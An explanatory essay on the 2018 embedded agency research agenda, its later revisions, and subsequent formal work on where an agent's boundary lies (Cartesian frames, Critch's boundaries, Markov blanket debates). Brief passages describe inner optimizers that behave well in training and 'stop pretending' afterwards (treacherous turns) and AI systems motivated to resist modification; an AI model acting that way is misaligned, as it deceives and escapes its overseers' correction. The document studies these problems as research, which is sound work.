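# Problems of agent theory that the 2018 embedded agency list left without a clear place

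## What did the 2018 list ask, and what counts as leaving a problem out?

Embedded agency is a topic in the theory of rational agents that concerns agents that are part of the world they act on. Most formal theories of choice describe a simpler agent, one that stands outside its environment and takes in observations and sends out actions through fixed channels. People, animals and robots, however, are physical objects inside the world they have to reason about, far smaller than that world and made of the same material.

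*Embedded Agency*, by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant (2018), gave the topic its current shape. Both were researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that studied the theory behind safe artificial intelligence. They sorted the difficulties of being an embedded agent into four subproblems (decision theory, embedded world-models, robust delegation and subsystem alignment) and named open problems under each. Five other questions have since become prominent: where an agent ends, how to tell whether a trained system has goals, which abstractions different minds share, how several agents interact, and what structure training produces inside a neural network. Whether the 2018 list left these out depends partly on what the text says, and the text has changed more than once.

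### Alexei and Emmy

In *Embedded Agents*, the introductory post of 29 October 2018, Demski and Garrabrant describe two characters. The first, Alexei, is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so the game is in effect a function from button presses to pixels. He can hold in his mind every game he might be playing, and he only has to find out which one it is, which he can do by playing. He never has to think about himself, because nothing in the game touches his brain.

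The mathematical counterpart of Alexei is AIXI, an ideal reasoner that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined. AIXI sends its environment an action, the environment returns an observation and a reward, and the cycle repeats. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could produce, gives short programs more weight than long ones, discards those that its observations contradict, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. No computer could run AIXI itself, so it has to be a different and more powerful kind of thing than the computable environments it considers. Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei and AIXI "dualistic". They admit to using AIXI as a foil, but they also treat it as a model of what a good theory looks like, because it makes them feel that they really understand how Alexei works. They want to understand Emmy in the same way.

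Emmy lives in the real world and has no fixed input and output channels. Her choice of action is a fact about the world that contains her, and since she will take only one action, it is unclear what it means for that action to be better than the others. She is smaller than her world, so she cannot store an accurate, detailed model of it, let alone a model of every world she might be in. She can reason about and improve herself, but she might corrupt her original goals in doing so. She is also made of parts, of the same kind as everything around her, so a threat can come from inside her.

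Each of the four complications of embedded agency inspired one of the subproblems. The lack of fixed channels leads to decision theory, the agent's small size to embedded world-models, self-improvement to robust delegation, and the agent's parts to subsystem alignment.

### Decision theory and the five-and-ten problem

Choosing is simple in principle for Alexei, because he has a function from actions to rewards and picks the action that scores highest. Emmy has no such function, because she is part of the environment it would describe. Demski and Garrabrant use "decision theory" to mean the problem of saying what optimisation is for an agent in her position.

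Their main example is the five-and-ten problem. An agent that cares only about money can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. It has its own source code and can prove theorems about it. Its program searches for a proof of some sentence of the form "if I take the five I get $x$, and if I take the ten I get $y$", where $x$ and $y$ can be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds such a proof with $x$ greater than $y$, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten. The world simply pays the agent whichever bill it took. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) show in *Embedded Agency*, the version they rewrote as a paper, that if the search runs long enough the agent always takes the five, even though one would expect the search to fail and the agent to take the ten.

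The proof goes as follows. Let $P$ be the sentence "if the agent takes the five it gets 5, and if it takes the ten it gets 0". Suppose that a proof of $P$ exists. The agent will find it, note that 5 is more than 0, and take the five. That makes $P$ true. The agent did take the five and did get 5, and the half about the ten holds as well, because in logic a conditional whose "if" part is false is true whatever follows. So if $P$ is provable, $P$ is true, and the agent can prove this much about its own program. At this point Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic from 1955, applies. Write $\Box X$ for "$X$ is provable". The theorem is

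$$\Box(\Box P \to P) \to \Box P.$$

Anyone who can prove that a proof of $P$ would make $P$ true can therefore prove $P$. The agent proves $P$ this way, and takes the five because it has proved that taking the ten would bring it nothing.

The error is to treat the "if" of deliberation as logical implication. Probability theory does not help, because an agent that is certain it will not take the ten gives that action a probability of zero, and would have to divide by zero to calculate what it could expect from taking it. The problem can remain even when the agent is uncertain of its own behaviour, as real agents arguably always are, since hardware can fail. Demski and Garrabrant answer that an agent 95% sure of facing the five-and-ten problem can still have the usual trouble within that 95%. Uncertainty may also make the hypothetical well defined but not sensible. For example, an agent might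 reckon that it would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, and then avoid turning right because a damaged agent is likely to come to other harm. Forcing the agent to try every action now and then does not solve the problem either, because a forced action does not show what the world would be like if the agent had taken that action deliberately.

Demski and Garrabrant are interested in the fact that an agent's knowledge of its own actions causes confusion even in an easy case, where the agent knows everything about the world and only has to pick the larger sum of money. They are not worried that intelligent machines will one day have this problem.

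The five-and-ten problem falls under the first open problem they name, logical counterfactuals, which is the problem of how to reason about what would happen if one took action B, given a proof that one will take action A. They also name environments that contain copies of the agent or trustworthy predictions of it. A case familiar to philosophers is Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor has filled a box or left it empty, depending on the choice it expects. The remaining problem in their introduction is logical updatelessness. Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, has an agent do whatever it would have wanted to commit itself to before it learned what situation it was in. This works if the earlier self could foresee every situation, but an embedded agent must be able to think of new possibilities later, so its earlier self does not know enough to make all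 the decisions.

### Embedded world-models

A Bayesian reasoner assigns a probability to each hypothesis in a set and updates those probabilities as evidence comes in. Many of the guarantees that make this method attractive assume realizability, meaning that the true hypothesis is in the set. Emmy cannot rely on this assumption, because a complete hypothesis about her world would also have to describe her in every detail, and an agent cannot hold a complete description of itself in its own head.

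Some guarantees still hold without realizability. A reasoner that gives a hypothesis $h$ the starting probability $\pi(h)$ will never fall behind $h$ in total predictive accuracy, measured by logarithmic score, by more than $-\log \pi(h)$, whatever the world turns out to be. Beyond prediction, much less is guaranteed. Demski and Garrabrant point out that the reasoner's beliefs may oscillate forever, its probabilities may be badly calibrated, and it may misidentify what causes what. The results they cite on how well AIXI acts, rather than how well it predicts, all assume realizability.

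Logical uncertainty, the first open problem under this heading, is uncertainty about the consequences of one's own beliefs. An agent that knew the true laws of physics and the exact starting state of the universe could still work out only a tiny part of what follows from them. Bayes' rule requires each hypothesis to assign a probability to each possible observation, and an agent that cannot calculate those probabilities does not know how much an observation supports a hypothesis. Garrabrant and four colleagues published an early attempt at a theory of logical uncertainty, *Logical Induction*, in 2016. A standard requirement of rational belief is that no series of bets should guarantee the believer a loss. One of the paper's ideas is to relax this requirement so that it covers only bets based on quickly computable facts.

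The introduction names two further problems. Multi-level modelling means keeping several descriptions of one world, such as one in terms of tables and another in terms of atoms, and moving between them. An ontological crisis occurs when an agent discovers that its model, or even its goal, refers to things that do not exist. The body of the paper adds naturalized induction, which means learning a model of the world that includes the agent itself, and anthropic reasoning, which deals with how many copies of the agent exist.

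### Robust delegation

An agent that can improve itself, or build a more capable agent to act for it, has to trust something smarter than itself. Demski and Garrabrant call the first agent the initial agent and the smarter one its successor. In one sense the initial agent holds all the power, since it decides what the successor will be like, but in another sense the successor does, since it is much more intelligent.

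Demski and Garrabrant describe the problem from the successor's side, though most people who think about it take the side of the initial agent, usually a human designer. They compare the successor to an adult trying to help a toddler get what it wants. The toddler may be too irrational to count as pursuing anything, or its aims may make sense only within a picture of the world that the adult can see is wrong. The adult can also make the toddler seem to want almost anything by setting up the questions in the right way. A successor that sincerely wanted to serve its maker would face much the same difficulties. Demski and Garrabrant therefore worry only partly that the successor might be malicious, because they also do not know what it would mean for a successor not to be malicious.

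The introduction lists three open problems under this heading. Vingean reflection is the problem of trusting a smarter agent without being able to predict what it will do, as a driver does when planning a route through an unfamiliar city and leaving the steering to a later self. Löb's theorem is an obstacle here too. An agent that trusts its future self because it trusts the output of its own reasoning becomes inconsistent, while one that trusts its future self for no reason may put off a task forever, reasoning that it can always do it later. Value learning is the successor's task of finding out what the initial agent wants. Corrigibility is a successor's willingness to let its maker modify it, even though most goals give it a motive to resist.

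The paper's fuller list also includes averting Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking a goal once somebody optimises hard for the measure. Two other entries are informed oversight, which concerns how a supervisor can learn enough about a system's work to judge it, and the tiling problem, which concerns how an agent can approve of successors that reason as it does. Demski and Garrabrant think these are more than practical problems for people who build machines, because an embedded agent's future self is just another part of its environment. For such an agent, keeping its goals over time is nearly the same as building a successor that shares them.

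### Subsystem alignment

Subsystem alignment is the problem of keeping an agent's parts from working against the whole or against each other. For example, an agent that wants to save the world may have to spend much of its time making money. If it creates a part of itself that cares only about money, there are then two agents with different goals. The new one may propose plans that seem only to make money but would destroy the world to make more.

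Conflict can also arise by accident. An agent that does not know how to solve a problem will often search a large range of candidate solutions and keep whichever scores best. If the range includes candidates that themselves search and optimise, the winner may be one of them, with an aim that only resembles the aim of the search. The one big open problem Demski and Garrabrant name here is how an outer optimiser can avoid producing adversarial inner optimisers. They suggest dividing it into cases where the agent creates inner optimisers on purpose and cases where it does so unwittingly, or starting with a restricted kind of optimisation such as induction.

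The whole list, as it stands in the 2019 paper, comes to this:

| Subproblem | Open problems in the introduction | Further problems in the body |
|---|---|---|
| Decision theory | Logical counterfactuals; copies and predictions of the agent; logical updatelessness | Reasoning about other agents; extortion; coordination |
| Embedded world-models | Logical uncertainty; multi-level modelling; ontological crises | Realizability; high-level models; naturalized induction; anthropic reasoning |
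| Robust delegation | Vingean reflection; value learning; corrigibility | The tiling problem; Goodhart's law; informed oversight |
| Subsystem alignment | Adversarial inner optimizers, intended or not | Benign induction; benign optimisation; transparency |

### What the authors claimed for the list

Demski and Garrabrant warn that the four complications are "very entangled with each other" and not "a partition". For example, an agent can improve itself only because it has parts. A world much larger than the agent may contain copies of it, and then the agent no longer has well-defined channels through which it acts. The subproblems overlap in the same way, and Demski and Garrabrant insist that the four complications are aspects of one problem. We can therefore infer rather little from a topic's placement under one heading, and a topic without its own heading may still appear under several.

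In the 2019 paper they describe the list as "largely a refactoring" of an earlier MIRI programme, not as a set of new problems. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2017) set out that programme under six headings: realistic world-models, decision theory, logical uncertainty, Vingean reflection, error-tolerant agent designs and value specification. Most of these have an obvious place in the new list. Logical uncertainty moved under world-models, and Vingean reflection and value learning moved under robust delegation. "Largely" is accurate because no heading in the older agenda corresponds to subsystem alignment.

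The reason for asking did change. Soares and Fallenstein had presented their topics as valuable to understand for aligning AI systems. *Embedded Curiosities*, the afterword to MIRI's series, treats the same problems as "an intellectual puzzle" rather than "an instrumental strategy". It explicitly denies that each problem corresponds to some way an AI system could fail. Nobody at MIRI imagined that a machine would cause a disaster by being "too Bayesian". MIRI thought that the basic concepts of agency are wrong, as their failure to carry over to embedded agents shows, and that developers who build powerful systems with confused concepts are in a bad position. The 2019 paper draws a comparison with the difference between science and engineering.

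However, MIRI also states in the afterword that curiosity "isn't the ultimate reason" for choosing these directions, and that most people who work on them are still motivated by risk from AI. The list records what two researchers and their colleagues found confusing, with safety as a background concern. They called it an informal survey and never claimed that it was complete, so the absence of a problem does not by itself show that they made a mistake.

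### Which text is the 2018 text?

*Embedded Agents* appeared on 29 October 2018, and *Subsystem Alignment*, the last of the four posts on the subproblems, followed on 6 November. A note on the illustrated version of *Embedded World-Models* lists fifteen slides added on 10 November. The section on self-reference, about the paradoxes that arise when a map is part of the territory it depicts, was not in the first posting and was probably added with those slides. The arXiv paper of February 2019 includes the section, so it was added within a few months at most.

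The larger revision came in August 2020, when, according to MIRI's page for the series, Demski and Garrabrant substantially updated all versions. They last revised the arXiv paper in October of that year. The blog posts still carry their 2018 dates but no longer have their original wording. Readers can recover most of the 2018 content using a change log, *Updates and additions to "Embedded Agency"* (2020). Newcomb's problem and its relatives, which had received a few sentences, got a full section in 2020, and so did the proposal to make agents explore at random. Another new section covered treacherous turns, in which a system behaves well during training and plans to stop afterwards, and limits on the length and running time of programs. "Inner optimizers" became "mesa-optimizers", to match the vocabulary of *Risks from Learned Optimization*, which appeared only in 2019, so a reader could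 wrongly conclude that the posts dated 2018 used the term first.

The February 2019 paper is the closest fixed text to the original posts. It is a light rewriting of them and predates everything in the change log. This makes it the safest source for what the list contained in 2018, though it is somewhat less reliable for the section on self-reference. Where copies of the original posts survive, they remain the final check.

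### Three grades

Some problems, such as counterfactuals and logical uncertainty, have their own subsections in "Embedded Agency". Demski and Garrabrant mention others only in passing, in anything from a bare list entry to a few sentences within a discussion of something else. Corrigibility, for example, appears among the open problems with a one-clause definition but has no subsection. The rest are absent, meaning they are not mentioned under any name.

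A problem's grade depends on the version. Newcomb's problem was mentioned only in passing in 2018 but has had its own section since 2020. The grade also depends on whether one looks for the question or the term. In the February 2019 paper, Demski and Garrabrant never use the term "treacherous turn", but they describe an inner optimizer that tries to do well in training while it looks for signs that training is over and it "can stop pretending". That counts as a passing mention of the problem, though a search for the term would miss it.

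## Where does an agent end and its environment begin?

Demski and Garrabrant deny that an embedded agent has a crisp boundary with its environment. In their discussion of world-models, they explain that an agent without a clear edge cannot leave itself out of its model of the world, so it faces paradoxes of self-reference as well as the sheer size of the world. They return to the boundary twice under decision theory. First, they imagine two robots, Emmy Model 1 and Emmy Model 2, that run the same source code and have had the same experiences. Emmy 1 might think that she controls what both robots do, or only what she does herself, depending on how she draws the boundary around "yourself". Later, they ask why correct choices look so easy to people who write down decision problems from outside. They answer that anyone who can try out one agent after another in the same problem has already done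 "most of the work" by dividing the universe into an agent and a remainder with a hole where the agent goes.

"Embedded Agency" does not list finding the edge of an agent as an open problem under any of its four headings. Its section on Newcomb-like problems, added in 2020, describes the five-and-ten problem as a matter of cutting a you-shaped piece out of the world, and Newcomb-like problems as cases where the world contains several pieces of roughly that shape. This puts the boundary question more plainly, but still treats it as part of the problem of counterfactuals. The boundary problem therefore counts as mentioned in passing, although the condition behind it, the lack of well-defined input and output channels, is the first of the four complications the paper lists.

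An agent or an outside observer can ask this question. Emmy Model 1 has to decide which parts of the world to treat as herself, while a biologist looking at a slime mould, or an engineer looking at a running program, must choose which parts of a physical system to treat as the agent. Most later work takes the observer's view, but Garrabrant's first attempt starts from what an agent can choose.

### Cartesian frames

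In *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant (2020) cites "Embedded Agency" in objecting that traditional models take "agent" and "environment" as primitives with a simple, stable input-output relation. He instead treats the division between them as one of many ways to describe a set of possible worlds.

Let $W$ be a set of possible worlds. A Cartesian frame over $W$ consists of a set $A$ of options for the agent, a set $E$ of options for the environment, and a function that takes one option from each and returns a world:

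$$C = (A, E, \cdot), \qquad \cdot : A \times E \to W.$$

A small frame fits in a table. In slides for a talk, Garrabrant (2020), in *Cartesian Frames*, uses an agent that carries an umbrella or does not, without knowing whether it will rain. There are four worlds, one for each combination:

| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | umbrella in rain | umbrella in sun |
| No umbrella | no umbrella in rain | no umbrella in sun |

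Garrabrant replaces outputs with facts that the agent can force to be true or false. The agent can ensure a set $S$ of worlds, such as the worlds with an umbrella, if some row of the table lies entirely inside $S$, because choosing that row gives a world in $S$ whatever the environment does. It can prevent $S$ if some row lies entirely outside $S$. It controls $S$ if it can do both. Here the agent controls only whether it carries an umbrella. It cannot ensure rain, because each row contains a sunny world.

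Inputs are defined similarly. An agent observes $S$ if it can make its choice depend on $S$. This means that for any two options $a_0$ and $a_1$, it also has an option that gives the same result as $a_0$ whenever the outcome is in $S$ and the same result as $a_1$ whenever it is not. The agent in the table does not observe the weather, because it has no option of carrying an umbrella only if it rains. It would observe the weather if we added two rows, "umbrella if and only if rain" and "umbrella if and only if sun". The added rows would also let it control whether its umbrella matches the weather.

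The same four worlds can be divided into agent and environment in other ways. Garrabrant gives the view of a powerless bystander, for whom the umbrella is as much a part of the environment as the rain, and that of a single agent combining the original agent and environment. One can also swap agent and environment, which exchanges the table's rows and columns and makes the weather the agent.

| Cut | Agent's options | Environment's options | Agent controls | Agent observes |
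|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person against weather | umbrella, none | rain, sun | whether there is an umbrella | nothing |
| Weather against person | rain, sun | umbrella, none | whether it rains | nothing |
| Bystander against everything | only one | all four worlds | nothing | everything |
| Person and weather together | all four worlds | only one | everything | nothing |

Observing a fact here means being able to condition one's choices on it. An agent with only one option does this trivially, so it observes everything. An all-powerful agent observes nothing, because of a theorem that no agent can both control and observe the same $S$ if the environment has any options at all. To prove the theorem, suppose that the agent observes $S$, and that some column of the table contains a world inside $S$, from row $a_0$, and a world outside $S$, from row $a_1$. The agent must then have an option that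 copies $a_1$ when the outcome is in $S$ and $a_0$ when it is not. In this column, that option's outcome cannot be in $S$, because it would then be $a_1$'s world, which is outside $S$. It cannot be outside $S$ either, because it would then be $a_0$'s world, which is inside. Every column must therefore lie wholly inside $S$ or wholly outside it. If the agent also controlled $S$, one row would lie wholly inside $S$ and another wholly outside, so every column would contain worlds of both kinds, which is a contradiction.

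Frames also allow comparisons between agents. A map from one frame to another, which Garrabrant calls a morphism, sends each option of the first agent to an option of the second, and each state of the second environment back to a state of the first. Pairing the first agent's option with the state sent back must give the same world as pairing the second agent's corresponding option with the original state. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) describes a driver who can take a seaside road or a highway and then discovers a third road through the country. There is a morphism from her old situation to her new one, which means that the new agent is at least as strong as the old. The same mathematics covers a sales department as a subagent of a corporation. The paper also uses it to treat a person who has made a binding commitment as a subagent of their earlier self, with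 fewer options than before.

This makes the position of the boundary matter less. If we ask only what an agent can bring about, we do not have to decide whether its output is the movement of its mouth or the words it speaks. But frames do not help anyone decide which boundary is right. Rohin Shah, then at DeepMind, summarised the theory for his Alignment Newsletter with a deliberately unnatural example, in which the atmosphere "chooses" whether to trap sunlight and the ice sheets either melt or stay frozen. The atmosphere qualifies as an agent under the definition. Within any one frame, the agent is also as cleanly separated from its environment as Alexei is from his game. Garrabrant placed the dualism in the description of the world rather than in the world itself, which leaves open whether anything in the world makes some descriptions better than others.

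### Critch's directed Markov blanket

In 2022 Andrew Critch, a researcher in AI safety, began a series of posts on boundaries, such as cell membranes, fences around yards and national borders. He opened by complaining that most formal accounts of living rational agents leave out living systems' need to have and maintain boundaries. He exempted "isolated pockets" of research on embedded agency, and gave Garrabrant and Demski's 2018 work as an example. The exemption is generous, because Demski and Garrabrant saw that theorists had taken a clean boundary for granted but did not discuss how a system maintains one. A commenter objected that theoretical biologists had written about living boundaries for decades. Critch agreed, and said his complaint concerned fields such as economics and game theory, which had not absorbed the idea.

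Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, defines a living system by four properties. First, it is a part of the world. Second, it has a boundary that approximately separates its interior, which he calls the viscera, from everything else. Third, the boundary has active features, through which influence flows outward, and passive features, through which it flows inward. Fourth, the boundary and viscera together make decisions that maintain all four properties.

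To make this exact, Critch models the world as a Markov chain, a process in which the next state depends only on the present one. He splits the complete state of the world at each time $t$ into four non-overlapping components: the viscera $V_t$, the active boundary $A_t$, the passive boundary $P_t$ and the environment $E_t$. These need not correspond to separate regions of space. In a perfect case, the environment influences the viscera only through the passive boundary, and the viscera influence the environment only through the active boundary.

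Real boundaries leak, and Critch measures the leaks in bits. The mutual information between $X$ and $Y$ given $Z$, written $I(X;Y\mid Z)$, is the amount that learning $Y$ reduces one's uncertainty about $X$ when one already knows $Z$. Infiltration is the information that gets in without passing through the boundary:

$$\text{Infil} = \operatorname{Agg}_{t}\; I\big((V_{t+1},A_{t+1});\,E_t \,\big|\, V_t,A_t,P_t\big).$$

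$\operatorname{Agg}$ stands for some way of combining the values over time, such as an average or a maximum. Exfiltration is the same thing in the other direction:

$$\text{Exfil} = \operatorname{Agg}_{t}\; I\big((P_{t+1},E_{t+1});\,V_t \,\big|\, A_t,P_t,E_t\big).$$

If both are zero, the system has a perfect information boundary. Critch calls the general case an approximate directed Markov blanket. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the term "Markov blanket" for a set of variables that, once their values are known, makes the variables inside it independent of those outside. "Directed" refers to the separate channels in and out.

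For example, suppose that the environment and the passive boundary each show a fresh, independent coin flip at every step, and that the active boundary never changes. The viscera at the next step copy the passive boundary, except that with probability $q$ they copy the environment directly. Someone who knows $P$ will find that the new $V$ differs from it only when the viscera copied the environment and the environment happened to differ from $P$, which has probability $q/2$. Write $h(x)$ for the uncertainty, in bits, about an event of probability $x$. The uncertainty about the new $V$ is then $h(q/2)$. Someone who also knows $E$ has no uncertainty in the half of cases where $E$ and $P$ agree, and uncertainty $h(q)$ in the other half. Infiltration is the difference:

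$$\text{Infil} = h(q/2) - \tfrac{1}{2}h(q).$$

Infiltration is 0 bits per step at $q=0$, where the boundary is intact. It rises to about 0.14 bits at $q=1/4$ and about 0.31 at $q=1/2$. At $q=1$ the viscera do not depend on the boundary, and infiltration reaches 1 bit, which is all the information in the coin flip. Exfiltration is zero for every $q$, because nothing inside affects the next flips.

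The fourth part of the definition concerns a decision rule, which takes the current viscera and boundary, but not the environment, as input and gives probabilities for the next viscera and the next active boundary. Such a rule misses any influence from the environment that reaches inside by another route, so, as Critch notes, it can be perfectly accurate only if infiltration is zero. If we measure a rule's error by its average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth, one of the two measures Critch suggests, then infiltration at a given step is exactly the smallest error that any decision rule can achieve. In the example with $q=1/4$, the best rule predicts that the viscera will match the passive boundary with probability 7/8, and its average error is still 0.14 bits per step.

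So the measure of leakage also shows how far we can treat the system as making its own choices. It does not show how good those choices are, because a rule can describe a foolish organism as accurately as a clever one. In Critch's sense, a system survives as long as some rule continues to describe it well, so the system's own actions must not make the rule inaccurate later. A corresponding rule describes the environment and stays accurate if the surroundings are hospitable enough. The definition is deliberately circular, since the property that the system perpetuates includes perpetuating that property.

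Critch can also distinguish crossing a boundary from violating it. When two paramecia open their membranes to exchange DNA, neither violates the other if each opens because its own decision rule leads it to. *«Boundaries», Part 3b* (Critch, 2022) applies the idea to several problems in the 2018 list, including corrigibility, inner optimizers and counterfactuals. A corrigible AI system, for instance, is one that opens its boundary to let people change it and stays out of the processes by which they decide whether to. Critch thinks boundaries are more fundamental than preferences and, partly for this reason, could determine what parties fall back on when bargaining fails. He argues that different observers can check a boundary by counting bits of mutual information, but can only infer preferences from behaviour.

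Garrabrant agreed in a comment that a boundary should screen off an agent's interior, but he thought it unrealistic to divide the boundary neatly into active and passive parts, because both sides or neither will seem to control some features. Critch replied that the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit among contributors, could settle such cases. It would always give an answer, but Garrabrant doubted that the resulting categories would be natural.

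A more serious difficulty with counting bits is that mutual information depends on a probability distribution over the histories of the world, which somebody has to supply. In the coin example, suppose that the passive boundary is a perfect sensor that always shows the same face as the environment. Infiltration is now zero even at $q=1$, when the viscera read the environment directly, because anyone who knows $P$ already knows $E$. The leak is physically the same, but the measure no longer detects it. A reader considering how to apply Critch's measure to Lenia, a cellular automaton with smoothly moving patterns, found a similar problem. If the distribution covers only worlds in which a single pattern drifts through empty space, many arbitrary divisions will leak very little. Adding bullets and rival patterns rules out these accidental boundaries, but then someone has to choose which situations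 count as realistic. The reader concluded that it would be better to start with a causal model and intervene on it, as in methods for finding agents in causal models. This seems right, and it weakens Critch's claim to objectivity, because two observers must first agree on which histories to count bits over.

### The moving grasshopper

The researcher Sam Eisenstat had a different objection, about things that move. Demski (2023) published it in *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets*, with Critch mainly in mind. The usual illustration, a grasshopper, comes from *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski*, another writer's summary of Demski's view as an imagined conversation, with corrections from Demski.

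Suppose we model the world as a network of variables, each recording the physical state of one small region of space at one moment. A Markov blanket is then a fixed set of nodes in the network. We can draw one around a grasshopper that sits still or moves with a known speed and direction. But a real grasshopper might hop left or right, depending on what it sees. The region on the left at the next moment contains a grasshopper in some histories and only grass in others, and so does the region on the right. If the blanket encloses both regions, it always encloses some grass, and if it encloses only one, it sometimes misses the grasshopper. Almost anything we would want to call an agent responds to stimuli in this way.

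Observing where the grasshopper goes does not help, because a Markov blanket is defined by the model's probabilities before any values are filled in. Once all the values are known, no node gives any further information about another, so every set of nodes is trivially a blanket. The only solution Demski saw was to build the model with a node for the grasshopper at each moment, wherever it is. But building that model requires already knowing where the grasshopper is, which the blanket was supposed to tell us.

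John Wentworth, who works on the theory of abstraction, replied that Demski's notion of a blanket was too narrow. A blanket can be any random variable that makes one part of the world independent of another, including a complicated function of the physical state, and not only a set of nodes in a given graph. For example, "the temperature of the grasshopper's surface" is well defined in every history, although different regions determine it in different histories. Demski accepted this and marked the post "no longer endorsed", with a pointer to Wentworth's comment.

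Wentworth had expected more resistance, so he raised an objection himself. If we do not know where an agent will be, he argued, we presumably do not know which function of the physical variables forms its Markov blanket. He still thought that agent boundaries were basically Markov blankets, but he granted that the simplest version of the idea lacked some account of where the agent is. Demski disagreed even with this concession, saying that he could know that surface temperature, lighting and so on add up to a blanket without knowing where the surface is.

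The two did not settle what is lost by using the broader notion. A blanket made of nodes in a causal graph inherits the graph's arrows, which show which influences go in and which come out, but an arbitrary function of the physical state has no arrows. Demski pointed out that Critch wanted these causal properties. Eisenstat was partly satisfied by Wentworth's reply but thought it raised many questions. One commenter suggested building a second, coarser causal model on top of the physical one, so that each intervention on the small parts corresponds to an intervention on the large ones. That would restore the arrows, but someone would still have to find the coarser model.

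Critch's own definition avoids the original objection because his four components are functions of the whole state of the world and may refer to different places at different times. The problem that Wentworth raised remains, because Critch states what conditions a good division into four components must satisfy but doesn't say how to find one.

### Map and territory

Demski began his post by endorsing an older criticism, "The Emperor's New Markov Blankets" by the philosopher Jelle Bruineberg and his colleagues. The paper criticises the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle, which says that any system that persists can be described as minimising a quantity related to surprise. Friston and his followers hold that every such system has a boundary, and that this boundary is a Markov blanket. Critch's view of boundaries is similar, but he rejects the idea that systems minimise such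 a quantity, arguing that many organisms settle for results that are good enough.

Bruineberg and his colleagues argue that this literature confuses models with the things they model. In statistics, a Markov blanket is a feature of a Bayesian network, which is a simplified model that somebody finds useful. Friston's followers often write as though blankets were physical boundaries that exist whatever model one uses. The critics suggested calling the two ideas "Pearl blankets" and "Friston blankets", and argued that the mathematics of Pearl blankets does not justify the metaphysical claims made about Friston blankets. Their paper drew more than thirty published commentaries. One proposed that the difference lies in the model that determines the blanket, not in the type of blanket, and asked what a model must be like for its blankets to be physical boundaries in space. This is a sensible way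 to continue, but it accepts that a blanket is first a feature of a model.

Some who work within the free energy principle have since made a similar concession. Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, write that a blanket indicates one possible way to divide a system into two interacting parts, "and nothing else". They define an object's type by the statistics of its blanket, that is, by how its boundary behaves over time. Replacing everything inside the object would not change its type if the boundary still behaved the same way.

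They also correct a technical point that had caused trouble. Suppose that the inside $z$, the boundary $b$ and the outside $s$ of a system change as follows, with independent noise added to each:

$$\frac{ds}{dt}=f_s(s,b), \qquad \frac{db}{dt}=f_b(s,b,z), \qquad \frac{dz}{dt}=f_z(b,z).$$

The inside and the outside never act on each other directly, so their paths are independent if we know the boundary's entire path over time. Earlier work usually looked for this independence in the system's long-run distribution over states. Beck and Ramstead point out that it generally does not appear there, even when the equations include no direct interaction between inside and outside.

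None of this refutes Bruineberg and his colleagues, because a modeller still has to choose the variables. The remaining question is whether a procedure given only the small-scale facts of a world, with no hint about what the objects are, will find the boundaries that people would draw.

### Finding boundaries in simulated worlds

Beck and Ramstead built an algorithm for this purpose. It takes partial observations of many small elements and labels each element by its current role, as part of an object's interior, its boundary or the environment. The labels can change from moment to moment, which matters for flames, waves and organisms. These keep their form while matter passes through them, and critics had said no Markov blanket could describe them. The algorithm favours labellings that make the behaviour of the whole system as simple as possible. They report that in small numerical experiments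 it correctly labelled the parts of Newton's cradle, a burning fuse, the Lorenz attractor (a standard example of chaotic motion) and a simulated cell.

The fuse example answers part of the grasshopper objection, because the flame moves through a fixed medium and the labels move with it. But it is an easier case, since the flame's direction is predictable, whereas the objection concerned things whose direction depends on what they meet. "Correctly" also means in agreement with human intuition, which Beck and Ramstead openly adopt as one of their two criteria, alongside a compact description. Because the method is meant to find objects of every kind, its success would not distinguish agents from other objects.

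In *Individuality from information and intervention*, Doubrovinski (2026) asks what makes a pattern in a cellular automaton an individual, and what makes it the same individual later. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all change according to the same local rule, and its patterns have no membranes to show an observer where they end. He measures information by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string, because it applies to a single history and requires no probability distribution over histories. He then adds interventions to detect leaks across the boundary that correlations can hide.

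The basic test is to replace the contents of a region, leave the rest of the grid unchanged, and let the automaton run. The region transmits to a later region if two conditions hold for some small number of bits $k$. First, a program of at most $k$ bits can locate the later region from what is known about the earlier one. Second, for at least three quarters of all possible replacements, the contents of the later region and at most $k$ further bits are enough to recover the replacement. The two regions are separate if, for at least three quarters of replacements, the later region carries no more than $k$ bits of information about the replacement. Individuals are then lines of descent through which such changes pass, and they can split or merge.

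Doubrovinski shows why a record of what happened is not enough to identify an individual. Suppose we follow a pattern through time by requiring its contents to change only a little at each step. This fails completely for a simple pattern, because the chain of steps can lead into empty space, where nothing changes. If the pattern has no shorter description, the chain takes longer to reach an empty region, because it can lose only about $k$ bits per step and must first lose nearly all of them. He also proves that two systems can have identical histories, and even identical records of which interventions make a difference, and still contain different individuals. Critch's measure takes only a distribution over histories, so a result of this kind counts against relying on it alone.

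In Doubrovinski's main example, a cell's next state depends on whether the number of active cells near it is odd or even. He proves that a square pattern with sides of length $q$ has split into four separate individuals by time $q$. The split holds over a range of thresholds $k$ that grows with $q^2$, so it does not depend on a finely tuned $k$. The theorem covers only one very regular rule, and it is unclear how easily anyone could apply the definitions elsewhere, since no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general.

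He starts with exact copies. Two identical patterns have the same contents, so their contents can't distinguish them, but disturbing one need not affect the other. If that is the test, Emmy Model 1 and Emmy Model 2 are two individuals. Advocates of functional decision theory, a relative of updateless decision theory, would have each robot choose as though it were settling the output of the program they share. Critch observes that an agent that reasons this way draws its boundary around every part of the world that runs the same function. He adds that this only moves the problem from physical space to the space of algorithms, where someone must still say which algorithms are the same. Both answers can be right, because the first concerns what happens if an outsider tampers with a robot and the second concerns what a robot should take itself to be deciding. If so, the observer and the agent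 need different boundaries.

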